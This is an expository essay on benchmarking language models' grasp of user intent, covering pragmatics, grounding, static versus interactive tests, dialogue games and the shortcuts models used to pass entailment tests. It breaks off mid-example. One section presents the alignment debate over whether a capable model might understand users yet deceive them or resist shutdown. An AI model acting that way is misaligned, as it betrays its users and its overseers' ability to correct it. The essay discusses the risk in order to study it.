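# Testing whether language models understand what people want: written benchmarks and live interaction

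## What understanding an intention involves

Understanding a person's intention means working out what outcome they want from an exchange. Their words may state that outcome fully, partly or wrongly. Suppose a cook says to a helper, "Pass me the knife," and the drawer holds a butter knife, a bread knife and a steak knife. The request fits all three. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022) use this case in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* to illustrate how a listener may have to infer from context what the words leave out.

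The helper can infer from the loaf on the board that the cook probably wants the bread knife. She can also ask which knife the cook wants, or hand over the likeliest one and see whether the cook sends it back. None of these is always best. Inference is quick, but it depends on the helper having noticed the loaf. A clarification question, which the listener asks before acting to find out what the person wants, takes a moment of the cook's time. Acting first and taking correction afterwards works well for a knife within arm's reach, but badly for anything hard to undo.

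Language models, the text-producing programs behind chat assistants, often get requests like the cook's. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) notes that people increasingly use them to get things done over many turns rather than through one fully specified query. A misreading in the first turn can then spoil all the work that follows. Understanding intentions also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because a system that faithfully pursues its user's wishes is of little use if it misunderstands them.

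### Words, meaning and goal

The cook's request is underspecified because it leaves out something the helper needs to carry it out as the cook wants. Even a complete sentence may not express everything the speaker wants. For the psychologist Herbert Clark's *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), a caller phoned 950 local merchants with short, ordinary requests. She asked one pharmacy, "Do you close before seven tonight?" The merchant told her no, they were open until nine. Her literal question called only for a yes or a no, but the merchant took her to be requesting the closing time as well. Her goal, which she never mentioned, was presumably to get to the shop while it was open.

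Understanding an intention involves distinguishing the words, what the speaker means by them, and what the speaker wants to achieve. Grammar is a poor guide even to what the speaker means. For example, "I want you to close the door" has the form of a statement but can serve as a request, as Perrault and Allen (1980) point out in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*.

Clark spelled out the layer of goals for another call, in which the caller asks a restaurant whether it accepts credit cards. She wants to decide whether to eat there, so she needs to know how she could pay, and therefore whether the restaurant takes any card she owns. If she had only one card, she would do best to ask about it by name. If she had all five of the cards then in circulation, she could simply ask about "credit cards", since any of them would do. The restaurateur can therefore infer her likely plan from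 the question she asked and the ones she could have asked but didn't. If the restaurant takes no cards, "no" is a true and complete answer, but the caller still doesn't know how else she could pay. Clark suggests that the restaurateur then moves up to her next goal, paying with something besides cash, and treats her as having asked what other ways of paying there are.

*Meaning* (1957), by the philosopher Paul Grice, gives an influential account of the middle layer, what a speaker means. On this account, to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce some effect in an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. In one wordless example, a policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving. A driver whose way is blocked stops whatever he thinks the policeman has in mind, but a driver who sees the wave stops because he recognises that the policeman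 wants him to, so only the wave means "stop".

For Grice, only a speaker's primary intention counts towards her meaning. If she gives a man information to get him to do something, what she wants him to do is not part of what she meant. This matters for testing comprehension, because a listener can understand everything a speaker meant and still miss what she wanted. But an obvious goal is often the best evidence of the meaning. In Grice's example, when a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, nobody brings him a bicycle pump, because he obviously wants to put the fire out.

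Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal content of the words. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) proposed a mechanism for it, based on people expecting each other to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. For example, a driver standing by a stationary car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. She has not said that the garage is open or sells petrol, but her reply would be irrelevant unless she thought this at least possible, so the driver can conclude that she does. He uses the conventional meaning of her words, the assumption that she is cooperating, the setting, and his background knowledge. He also relies on both of them having all this available and knowing or assuming that they do.

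The same words can carry a different message when the background changes. In *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (2023), the computational linguist David Schlangen gives the example of one person offering coffee and the other answering, "It's late." Whether that means yes or no depends on whether the second person wants to stay awake, and the first has to know something about that to understand the reply.

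Grice allowed that the purpose of a conversation may be definite from the start, may be vague, or may evolve as people talk. He also noticed that people can share an immediate aim while their ultimate aims conflict. Two people mending a car together both want it to run, but each may be planning to drive off in it and leave the other behind. A listener therefore sometimes has to keep track of a speaker's intent throughout the conversation, because the opening request may not reveal it.

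### Common ground

The driver and the passer-by could understand each other because they had common ground, which is what the participants in a conversation know and know that they share. Conversational grounding is the process of building common ground during the conversation by acknowledging, checking and repairing. The classic treatment, Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991), begins with a recorded exchange between two people they call Alan and Barbara. Alan asks, with some stumbling, whether Barbara and her husband have a car. Barbara says, "have a car?" Alan says yeah, and only then does Barbara answer no. Her echo showed Alan that she had not yet understood him. Clark and Brennan argue that at that stage he had produced an interrogative sentence but had not managed to ask her anything.

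In their model, a contribution to a conversation takes two people and has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person offers an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. A complaint or a puzzled echo is negative evidence. People also look for positive evidence, such as a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits, as an answer fits a question. Because a fitting reply both shows understanding and moves the talk along, conversations do not fill up with confirmations of confirmations.

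The participants try to reach the mutual belief that they have understood each other well enough "for current purposes", rather than perfectly, and the standard depends on the purpose. The gist is enough for gossip, while someone taking down a telephone number may repeat it back digit by digit. Two people can also hold different standards in the same conversation. Clark and Brennan imagine that a father teaching a five-year-old boy to work a machine keeps checking long after the boy is satisfied that he has understood.

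This account also explains why the cook did not just name the knife. Under an older principle, speakers should spend no more effort than they need to produce an utterance the listener will readily understand. Clark and Brennan replace it with a principle of least *collaborative* effort, under which speaker and listener try to minimise the total work they both do from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Saying something rough and letting the listener help often takes less work than composing a flawless request, and sometimes the speaker does not know enough about the listener to compose one. Underspecified requests are therefore normal in efficient conversation, provided the listener can help.

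### Two senses of "grounding"

Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that researchers who build language technology often use "grounding" for any linking of text to data or to something other than text, such as an image, whereas cognitive scientists use it for establishing the mutual information that two people need to communicate. The first usage is closely related to "symbol grounding", which Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, describe as the way words acquire meanings by connecting to sensorimotor experience of the world.

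In the kitchen, tying the word "knife" to certain objects in the drawer is grounding in the engineers' sense. The cook and the helper are grounding in Clark's sense when they agree that "the small one" will mean the paring knife for the rest of the evening. A robot might be able to pick out every knife in view but have no way to find out which one the cook meant.

Chandu and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with two ways of answering a query. In static grounding, a person asks for the weather and the system looks it up in a database that everyone assumes is correct. The system only has to link the query to the data. In dynamic grounding, the system may first ask for clarification or acknowledge what it has heard, and the person clarifies or confirms. They repeat this until they have enough common ground for the look-up to be useful. Chandu and colleagues argue that the cognitive scientists'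 definition includes the engineers' definition, and that the field should prioritize dynamic grounding because it is closer to real experience.

Even dividing grounding into two senses is a simplification. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) cites Coelho Mollo and Millière's list of five notions that people often conflate: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic grounding. For the study of intent, the most important distinction is between connecting words to things and connecting people to each other. The full phrase "conversational grounding" refers to connecting people. Language use is "situated" when it depends on a setting the participants share, such as the cook's kitchen.

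### Static and interactive tests

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets people compare models consistently. Schlangen describes the usual rule in *On General Language Understanding* (2023). The evaluator compares the system's response with a known, expected response, and the system's assumed quality depends on how well they match.

A static test has fixed inputs and scores one response to each. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) explains that this design is appealing because a fixed input and a unique reference answer give every model the same standardised setting. A static version of the kitchen case would describe the scene, including the loaf, and ask which knife the cook wants. A model can pass by inferring the answer from the description. If it asks a clarifying question instead, a scorer might give it credit for asking, but the item ends there because there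 is no cook to answer.

*Skill Issue* (2026) defines interactive benchmarks as ones that evaluate models as agents whose actions affect an evolving environment. In such a test, the model would get a reply to the clarification question and a complaint about the wrong knife. Its score could depend on whether the cook ended up with the right knife and how much trouble it took.

The number of turns in a test does not determine whether it is static or interactive. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a benchmark for spoken dialogue systems, describes an earlier test of conversational timing in which the model produces its own replies in a long conversation, but the user's speech was collected in advance and stays the same whatever the model says. That makes the test static, even though it has many turns. A test with a fixed list of tasks can also be interactive. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey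 of how people design benchmarks, cites Asuka-Bench, which has a fixed list of 50 web-development tasks but lets the model revise its work after feedback from trials in a browser. The survey warns against treating "static" and "interactive" as successive eras. The warning is fair, because a fixed list of tasks can give every model the same starting point without fixing what happens afterwards.

### A map of language use

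Schlangen drew his map of language use in response to GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of written tests, and to the question of what "general" should cover. He also asked test-makers to say what they think understanding is, for the sake of construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure).

The map's vertical axis runs from highly interactive language use at the bottom, where a listener can interrupt at any moment, to writing and recorded messages at the top, where the addressee has little chance to influence what the speaker says. The horizontal axis runs from people who share a long history or a rich setting, on the left, to people who share neither. Face-to-face conversation is at the origin, at the bottom left. In the top-right corner, the writer has to make most of the meaning clear in advance, since the reader can neither intervene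 nor rely on much shared context. Schlangen points out that children start near the origin and move outwards, reaching some regions only through schooling, while language technology began with formal writing and has been moving the other way.

A reading-comprehension item, with a passage and a question about it, belongs in the top-right corner, where Schlangen placed the large general benchmarks of the time. He did not place chats or building tasks, but their positions are fairly clear from the axes.

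A typed chat with an assistant lies well below the reading item, because either party can ask, correct or change course, but it is not at the bottom. Among the media that Clark and Brennan compared, it is closest to a conference between two computer terminals. Turns arrive promptly and in order and stay on the screen for a while, but neither party can see or hear the other, and even a well-timed "okay" is hard to manage. On the horizontal axis, a new chat starts far to the right, with little in common beyond the words typed so far, and moves left as the conversation builds up a history. An assistant that keeps a memory between sessions could start further left. How much further depends on whether what the two established last time survives being compressed into stored notes, a problem that *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines.

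A joint building task, in which two partners work on the same pieces and talk as they go, is close to the kind of task this idea came from. Clark and Brennan quote an expert guiding a novice through the assembly of a pump. The expert tells the novice to take the spout, adds that it is the little one that looks like the end of an oil can, and waits for the novice to say okay before explaining where to put it.

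## The arguments for and against testing in live use

Schlangen argues in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023) that a reading test is not enough to assess a program, because examiners can take much less for granted about a program than about a person. An employer hiring someone to help assemble pumps could watch each applicant build a pump with a colleague, but for human applicants a reading test may well be enough.

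### What an exam takes for granted

His example is Steff, who is sitting a language exam for university admission. Steff reads short paragraphs, answers questions about them, then heads for a door. "The other one," says the proctor. Outside, Steff greets a friend with "next time", and the friend answers, "drinks?" Nobody grades these exchanges, but they take some understanding. "The other one" refers to a particular door only because of where Steff was walking, and "next time" makes sense only to a friend who knows about the exam.

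Examiners cannot observe understanding directly, so they have to infer it from behaviour. When they examine a person, they already know that the person uses language every day, and the exam measures something more specialised, such as a second language or the reading of technical prose. A program has no such background, so if it earns the same mark as Steff, the mark gives less reason to believe that it could follow the proctor or answer the friend. People also learn their language from material other than the exam's, whereas developers often train a specialised model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. Machine learning is very good at finding patterns that raise the score, whether or not they have anything to do with understanding. Schlangen concludes that written tests need tests of language in use beside them, but he does not propose abolishing the written ones.

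The premise about background is less clear-cut than it was in 2023, since chat assistants now talk with people all day. But a person's everyday competence is informative partly because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can pass a written exam, for example, can nearly always take a hint from the proctor. The same may not hold for a program, and finding out requires both written and live tests.

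### Kinds of validity

To judge construct validity, psychologists look for several kinds of support. The weakest is face validity, which a test has if it looks like a measure of the ability. Counting the letter "o" in a text does not look like a test of understanding, while answering questions about the text does. Schlangen thinks that tests of language models rely too heavily on face validity. He gives a typical written item, in which a passage about Barq's root beer includes the facts that the Barq family owns the brand and Coca-Cola bottles it. The question is whether Barq's is a Pepsi product. This looks like a comprehension question, but a model with enough knowledge of soft drinks could answer it correctly without the passage.

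Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the situations in which people ordinarily use the ability being tested. Steff's exchanges after the exam would do very well by this standard. The exam would do reasonably well, since people sometimes have to answer questions about written passages, but it covers a small part of what they do with language.

A test has convergent validity if models that score well on it also tend to score well on other tests of the same ability. Schlangen allows that large collections of tests, such as BIG-bench and HELM, may provide some evidence of this. But if every test in a collection consists of written questions, their agreement is weak evidence about ability in conversation.

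All of this depends on having a theory of the ability, from which test-makers can predict what should correlate with what. Schlangen proposes a theory in which a language user keeps track of the language, how the world works, the present situation, what people have said so far, and what the people involved believe, want and intend. Four processes connect this knowledge to the ongoing conversation: taking in speech bit by bit, conversational grounding, learning new facts and terms, and connecting words and gestures to the surroundings. For intent, the crucial part is the knowledge of what people believe and want, which reading tests may barely measure. Schlangen points out in *On General Language Understanding* that a reader may be able to understand a self-contained text without thinking about its author.

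### Dialogue games

A realistic situation can still make a bad test. Schlangen imagines a household robot helping someone assemble furniture. The person sends it to another room to fetch the box cutter from "the drawer", and it shouts back that the cutter isn't in the drawer with the tools and asks which drawer they meant. Such a robot would be useful, but the scene does not isolate language well enough, because a robot that came back with nothing might have understood the request but failed to grip the cutter.

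He therefore proposes dialogue games. In such a game, which starts and finishes at definite points, the designer gives the players a goal that they have to reach mainly by using and understanding language. Even booking a train ticket fits this definition. Designers decide what objects the game involves, whether the players type or speak, what they can see of each other, who does what, and what counts as success. Each decision changes which abilities the game exercises. If one player must describe a picture so that the other can pick it out, the game mostly tests reference. In a negotiation, each player has to work out what the other wants. Fixed roles, such as instructor and follower, make a game easier because the players have less to coordinate.

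Games also make it possible to score replies that no answer key could list in advance. Schlangen describes TEACh, a set of recorded household tasks in a simulated home. A "commander" who can see everything instructs a "follower" who sees only part of the home and may ask questions. A model takes over the follower's actions from some point in the recording, and the simulator carries them out. The score depends on whether the right things in the house have changed, so the model need not copy every recorded action. However, nobody replies if the model asks a new question. Schlangen considers play with real people the most informative way to evaluate interactive systems. He and his colleagues later built clembench, a benchmark of games between models.

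Games need validity arguments as much as exams do. In MeetUp, a game Schlangen helped design, two players who cannot see each other move through separate copies of a virtual building and have to end up in the same room. The designers wanted both players to take the initiative, but often one player stopped moving and answered questions while the other searched. This is a sensible way to win, but it is poor evidence that both players can collaborate.

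### The octopus

Advocates of interactive testing often appeal to a separate argument about how a system could come to understand language. The best-known version is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people can use them to evoke, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. They conclude that a system trained only to predict text has no way of learning this relation, however much text it gets, because its training data contains expressions but no intents.

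Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to write that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus has never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with the things they refer to, so it cannot help. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

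The bear scenario is not a very good test. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) object in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* that many people might fail it, and that someone who fails to keep up a conversation may still understand the language. No one has shown that the octopus must fail, either, since a model could have learned advice about sticks and bears from the web.

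Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and on a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Its developers then show it a photograph and ask how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that this test would be unfair, and say that this is their point, because the training data lacked what the question requires. They also accept that a system could learn some meaning from text that comes with pictures or other signs of what people intended. Their strict argument therefore doesn't apply to present-day assistants, which are also trained on images and human feedback.

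Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, take a similar view of learning. They describe five widening "World Scopes": a curated collection of texts, the text of the internet, perception, physical action, and social life. They suggest that a system that had watched endless video would probably still not know whether a ceramic plate or a paper one makes a better frisbee, because it would never have thrown either. Social life lets a learner find out how words affect people, as when a toddler learns the force of "You're so lame!" by saying it to someone.

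Bisk and colleagues also claim that nobody can experiment on social intelligence with a fixed collection of texts. They add that dataset builders usually throw out examples on which annotators disagree, although such cases still come up in real use.

The claims about learning and testing do not imply each other. Even if the octopus argument is right, a static test can expose what is missing, as the question about the dogs does. If the argument is wrong, and text alone can teach a model everything about meaning, a reading test still cannot show what the model does with the answer to a clarification question. Schlangen's case for dialogue games does not depend on the octopus argument, and he says that nothing rules out running such tests on large language models.

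### How much can words teach?

The strongest reply to the octopus argument comes from *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022), which argues that a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and not mainly in the things the word refers to. People would still know what "postage stamp" meant if a country made its stamps out of clear glass, tracked them entirely online, or printed them larger than a house for very large parcels. They know, roughly, that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it, so they understand the concept through its relations to payment, letters and delivery. Similarly, most people can say little about what force or mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about *f* = *m* · *a* still have meaning.

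Text carries a lot of information about such relations, because people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite evidence that models recover the relations, including a model trained only on text that arranged its colour words much as colours themselves are arranged. More recently, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map language models' word representations onto vision models' representations closely enough to retrieve visual concepts from text.

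Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, extends the reply. He separates inferential semantics, or how pieces of text relate to each other, from referential semantics, or how they relate to the world. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by lining up word representations from two languages, without telling the program which words match. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential semantics. He calls the reference it demonstrates "weak" because it links the words to another representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

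The reply is convincing about stamps and colours, but less so about intent. Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus could not pick out a coconut. They also say that models still lacked knowledge of the goals and desires that drive how people use words, which is a large gap for an assistant. Whether current models still have this gap needs to be tested, because it can't be inferred from the fact that they learned from text. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) grants that no language model can by itself carry out an instruction in the world, but holds that one could in principle master language much as a person does.

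Some philosophers reject the whole approach. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that relations among concepts are not enough to give a model's words meaning, partly because models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions. Even if that is correct, it concerns what the model means by its own words. The paper accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from those words, and a model might work out which knife the cook wants without meaning anything by its reply. The wider dispute is still open, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has one section on the sceptical case and another on the replies to it.

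Piantadosi and Hill argue that whether a system has a concept depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which researchers can study directly. This view also counts against the claim that only interaction can reveal understanding. It is more defensible to claim only that interaction brings out some abilities, such as asking for clarification and repairing misunderstandings, that a fixed list of questions cannot test.

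### Small worlds

The oldest objection to testing language in constructed situations concerns SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. As *SHRDLU the Robot* describes it, the program controlled a simulated arm above a table of coloured blocks. SHRDLU moved the blocks and answered questions in response to what a person typed, and it could discuss its "motives" for its actions. This interaction was a dialogue game by Schlangen's definition.

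The philosopher John Haugeland argued in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) that SHRDLU did so well only because its world contained nothing that could require real understanding. He imagined offering it a squirtgun for a big red block. SHRDLU does not know the word "trade". Told that a trade is a free exchange of property, it does not know "free", and each further definition contains another unknown word. Haugeland would have liked it to make a counter-offer, which would require understanding, among other things, that a second squirtgun is worth less than the first. A physicist can ignore friction because its effects are small and separable, but Haugeland thought almost anything might turn out to be relevant to a trade, so nobody can study a small part of trading in isolation. He still credited Winograd's work with helping to establish this.

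This complaint about programs is now much weaker. In The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026), a blogger describes asking the assistant Claude to pretend it had a blocks world, then making it Haugeland's offer. Claude replied that it had no real way to accept a squirtgun, but that it could add a red block if the blogger wanted one. When the blogger suggested that they agree on who owned what, Claude accepted the deal and joked about using the squirtgun to threaten uncooperative pyramids.

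The complaint about tests still holds, because a model that can haggle may have no chance to do so while stacking blocks, in which case a perfect stacking score would be no evidence that it can. The blogger's experiment allowed almost any topic, but no separate simulation kept track of the blocks, so there was nothing to check Claude's moves against.

Schlangen quotes Haugeland and takes the point as a warning not to simplify away the real difficulties. His answer relies partly on the theory of abilities described above, which requires designers to state which abilities a game exercises and which it leaves out. He also proposes ordering games from simple to complex. Designers can make a game more complex by adding more kinds of objects, letting the world change while the players talk, replacing typing with speech, or making the roles more equal. If two models do equally well on a simple game,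 the one that does better on a harder game ranks higher.

This answers about half of the objection. An evaluator who follows the scheme will not mistake a blocks game for a test of everything, and can see whether a model's performance holds up as the restrictions are removed. But at every level the designer still decides what can matter, and Haugeland thought it impossible to do that without losing the phenomenon. Schlangen also wants to limit the background knowledge that a game requires, so that it measures language and not memory, but recognising what someone wants often depends on such knowledge. The cook's helper chooses the bread knife because she knows what people do with loaves. Small worlds are therefore better for exposing weaknesses than for certifying strengths. If a model misreads a plain request when there are only six blocks on the table, the complexity of the world cannot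 explain the failure.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Pessimists about AI alignment have a different objection, which applies to both exams and games. They expect a very capable system to understand people perfectly well and pursue something else. Knowing what people want is useful whatever one's own aims are, even if the aim is to deceive them. A model's description of what a helpful assistant would do is therefore weak evidence about what the model will do. For example, if a user types that they are about to switch the system off and the model answers "of course", the exchange doesn't test how it would respond to a real attempt.

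Optimists reply that in current models, understanding and cooperation largely come from the same source, a vast record of how people do things. When a model turns "I spilled something, can you help?" into steps for a robot, such as finding a sponge and bringing it over, it recognises the goal and serves it in one process. Optimists also point out that when earlier language models stopped imitating people well, they failed in ways such as repeating one phrase over and over, which is useless but does not amount to skilfully pursuing a rival goal. Pessimists answer that good conduct in familiar situations does not show what a more capable system would do in unfamiliar ones. Optimists ask when the good conduct is supposed to fail, and in which systems.

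Behaviour in tests can narrow this disagreement but cannot settle it. The optimists are right that a general argument about powerful agents does not show that a particular assistant ignores its users. But their point about repetition covers only failures caused by incompetence, and a capable agent can also do the wrong thing competently. The pessimists' example of the switch is partly a reason to prefer interactive tests, in which an evaluator can watch what a system does after it agrees to something.

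*Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) distinguishes alignment with human values from alignment with the way people hold conversations. An assistant aligned with human values can still mislead a patient or a client if it loses track of the common ground, and the paper treats this as a safety problem in its own right.

Suppose a model plays the cook's helper in hundreds of simulated kitchens, nearly always hands over the right knife, and asks when it is unclear which one is needed. This would be good evidence that the model can work out the cook's intentions and that it acts on them in kitchens like these. Sugawara and Tsugita recommend stating results this way, as understanding under specified conditions, and treating the test as inductive evidence of understanding, not a definition of it. The result would not show that the model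 could manage a month-long project for a client who keeps changing her mind, or that it would still serve the cook if its training had rewarded something else. It also would not show whether the word "knife" means anything to the model. A bad result would be harder to interpret, because a score alone does not separate a model that cannot tell what the cook wants from one that can tell but does not act on it.

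Even a perfect record would leave out the commitment that people expect from each other. Schlangen observes that in ordinary life, a reply that shows understanding is also a commitment. If the helper hands over the wrong knife, the cook can ask why, and the helper has to answer for it. Schlangen doubts that such commitment can ever exist without a human who takes responsibility.

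## Logic and paraphrase tests

For several years, researchers mostly tested a program's understanding of English by showing it one or two sentences and asking about their meaning. Each question had a known answer, so a computer could score thousands of them. Questions about entailment, paraphrase and pronouns were among the most common.

### What the items ask

In a textual entailment item, the model has to judge whether one text establishes the truth of another. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the news, in which the text reports that lung cancer has killed Dana Reeve, 44, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve. The second text is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The correct answer is that this does not follow. Readers who remember the riding accident that paralysed him have to set that knowledge aside, because only what the first text supports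 counts.

A paraphrase item is a question about whether two sentences mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) pairs "Can a bad person become good?" with "Can a good person become bad?" The two sentences contain the same words, but the correct answer is no.

A Winograd schema asks what a pronoun refers to. It is named after Terry Winograd, who wrote the program SHRDLU and whose 1972 thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." In this sentence, "they" refers to the councilmen, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned such pairs of sentences into a test. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a rule such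 as "choose the nearest noun" has a 50% chance of being right. The test also excludes sentences with only one possible answer, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant.

None of these items requires the reader to work out who is speaking, why, or what anyone should do about it. Someone who wonders whether a bad person can become good might want a philosophical argument, or might have a brother who is about to leave prison. A friend would answer the two very differently, but the paraphrase item has the same answer either way. The Winograd schema comes closest to testing an understanding of intentions, because the reader needs to know why a council might refuse a permit. But it tests only the motives of the people in the sentence, not those of its writer.

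Such items still test something an assistant needs. If a cook says, "Take the loaf out of the bag and slice it," a helper who thinks "it" means the bag will get the task wrong. Failing these tests is therefore stronger evidence against a model than passing them is in its favor. The items also differ in how natural they are. Kocijan and colleagues point out that people do not ordinarily label pairs of sentences as entailment or contradiction, whereas they resolve pronouns all the time, usually without noticing any ambiguity.

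### How models passed them

In *GLUE* (2018), Wang, Singh and colleagues combined nine existing tasks, including entailment, paraphrase and a version of the Winograd schemas, and averaged the results into a single score. They hoped to encourage programs that could process language in general, not just for one task or dataset. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) observes that this framing suggested success on the chosen tasks was at least progress towards fully solving language understanding.

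Systems improved quickly on these tests. By early July 2019 the best one scored 88.4 on GLUE, against an estimated 87.1 for people without special training. Systems took a little longer to outscore people on the harder SuperGLUE, which includes the question about Barq's root beer. When Schlangen checked its leaderboard in June 2023, the top score was 91.3, against 89.8 for people. On the Winograd schemas, no system did much better than chance at a contest in 2016, but by November 2019 one had answered 90.1% of a standard set of 273 correctly.

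The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the challenge's organisers, now agree that solving the schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning.

Two sets of specially built items showed what some of the tricks were. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that entailment models were checking whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut works for many ordinary items but fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor." They built a test called HANS, in which this shortcut or a similar one gives the right answer for half the items and the wrong answer for the other half. They tested four models trained on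 MNLI, the largest entailment collection in GLUE. The models were nearly always right when the shortcut worked. When it failed, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. Even BERT, the strongest of the four, was never right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

The training data explains much of this. In MNLI, 2,158 examples fitted the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradicted it, so a model could learn the shortcut with little loss of accuracy.

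PAWS did the same for paraphrase. BERT correctly classified more than 90% of a large collection of question pairs from the website Quora, but only about 33% of PAWS pairs made by rearranging the words of Quora questions. After Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 such pairs to its training, its accuracy on PAWS pairs rose to 85%. BERT could therefore learn that word order matters, but it had hardly needed to for the original collection, so its score above 90% there did not reveal the problem.

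### Where the tests stand now

Developers have largely stopped reporting entailment scores. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that GPT-3, from 2020, was the only large language model whose release paper had included one. They tested six Llama and Mistral models on five entailment benchmarks. The best models reached 80–90% on some benchmarks but stayed below 70% on ANLI, whose items people had written to defeat models. The models tested were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so their scores are a poor guide to the assistants of 2026.

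Madaan and colleagues looked at 40 MNLI items that the largest model was marked wrong on, and found that all of them were open to some interpretation. In one case the right label depended on an unstated attitude towards Cuba, and 31 out of 100 people agreed with the model. On items like these, the benchmark doesn't measure comprehension very well, because a reader who needs to know the writer's attitude can't ask about it, and the scorer marks one guess as correct.

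Rewording old items can still lower scores. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rephrased items from WinoGrande, a much larger fill-in-the-blank successor to the Winograd schemas. Every model they tested did worse on the new versions, and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 fell from 78% to 70%. They conclude that WinoGrande overestimates models' reasoning. But the drop is hard to interpret because they also changed the scoring. For the original items, they measured the probability the model assigned to the words after the blank, and for the rephrased items, the probability it assigned to the words that filled the blank. The models were also old by 2025. GPT-4 had already reached 87.5% on WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people.

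Many other written tests have stopped separating the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the top five scores on each of 60 text benchmarks. On 29 of them, the scores were so close that the differences were mostly within the margin of error. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this can mean that models have mastered the task, or only that the test is too coarse to find their remaining weaknesses.

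### Paraphrase as a test of intent

In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) give a model two paraphrases of the same request and check whether it treats them alike. This is a better use of paraphrases than asking the model whether two sentences mean the same. In their opening example, a traveller at an airport asks whether there is any way to get to Terminal B faster. The traveller might instead have said that the terminal was far away and asked about shortcuts, and a model that understood the request should respond to both versions in the same way.

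Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so Kunievsky and Evans compare distributions of answers, meaning how often each answer comes up over many attempts. They define understanding of intent by two conditions:

- **Consistency:** if two prompts have the same intent, the model's answers to them have the same distribution.
- **Sensitivity:** if two prompts have different intents, the distributions differ.

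The sensitivity condition is necessary because a model that gave the same answer to every prompt would be perfectly consistent. In practice, the conditions apply to the part of the answer that matters, so "Three" and "3" count as the same answer to a sum. An evaluator can also tolerate small differences between distributions.

To measure how nearly a model meets the conditions, they ask it for numbers and work out why the numbers vary. If *v* is the answer, *I* the intent and *p* the prompt, the total variance splits into three parts:

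Var(*v*) = Var(E(*v* | *I*)) + E(Var(E(*v* | *p*) | *I*)) + E(Var(*v* | *p*))

E stands for an average. The first term on the right is how much the average answer varies between intents. The second is how much it varies between phrasings of one intent, and the last is how much answers vary when the model gets the same prompt again. Dividing each term by the total gives the intent, articulation and residual shares, which add up to one. A model that understands intent should have a large intent share and an articulation share close to zero. The right residual share depends on the question. It should be tiny for "What is 1+1?" but not for a request for a random joke.

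Suppose we ask a model how many minutes people usually wait for a bus (intent A) and for a doctor (intent B), and phrase each question in two ways. Its average answers to the two phrasings are 10 and 12 minutes for the bus, and 20 and 22 for the doctor. The average is therefore 11 for the bus, 21 for the doctor, and 16 overall. When we repeat any one prompt, the answers have a variance of 4.

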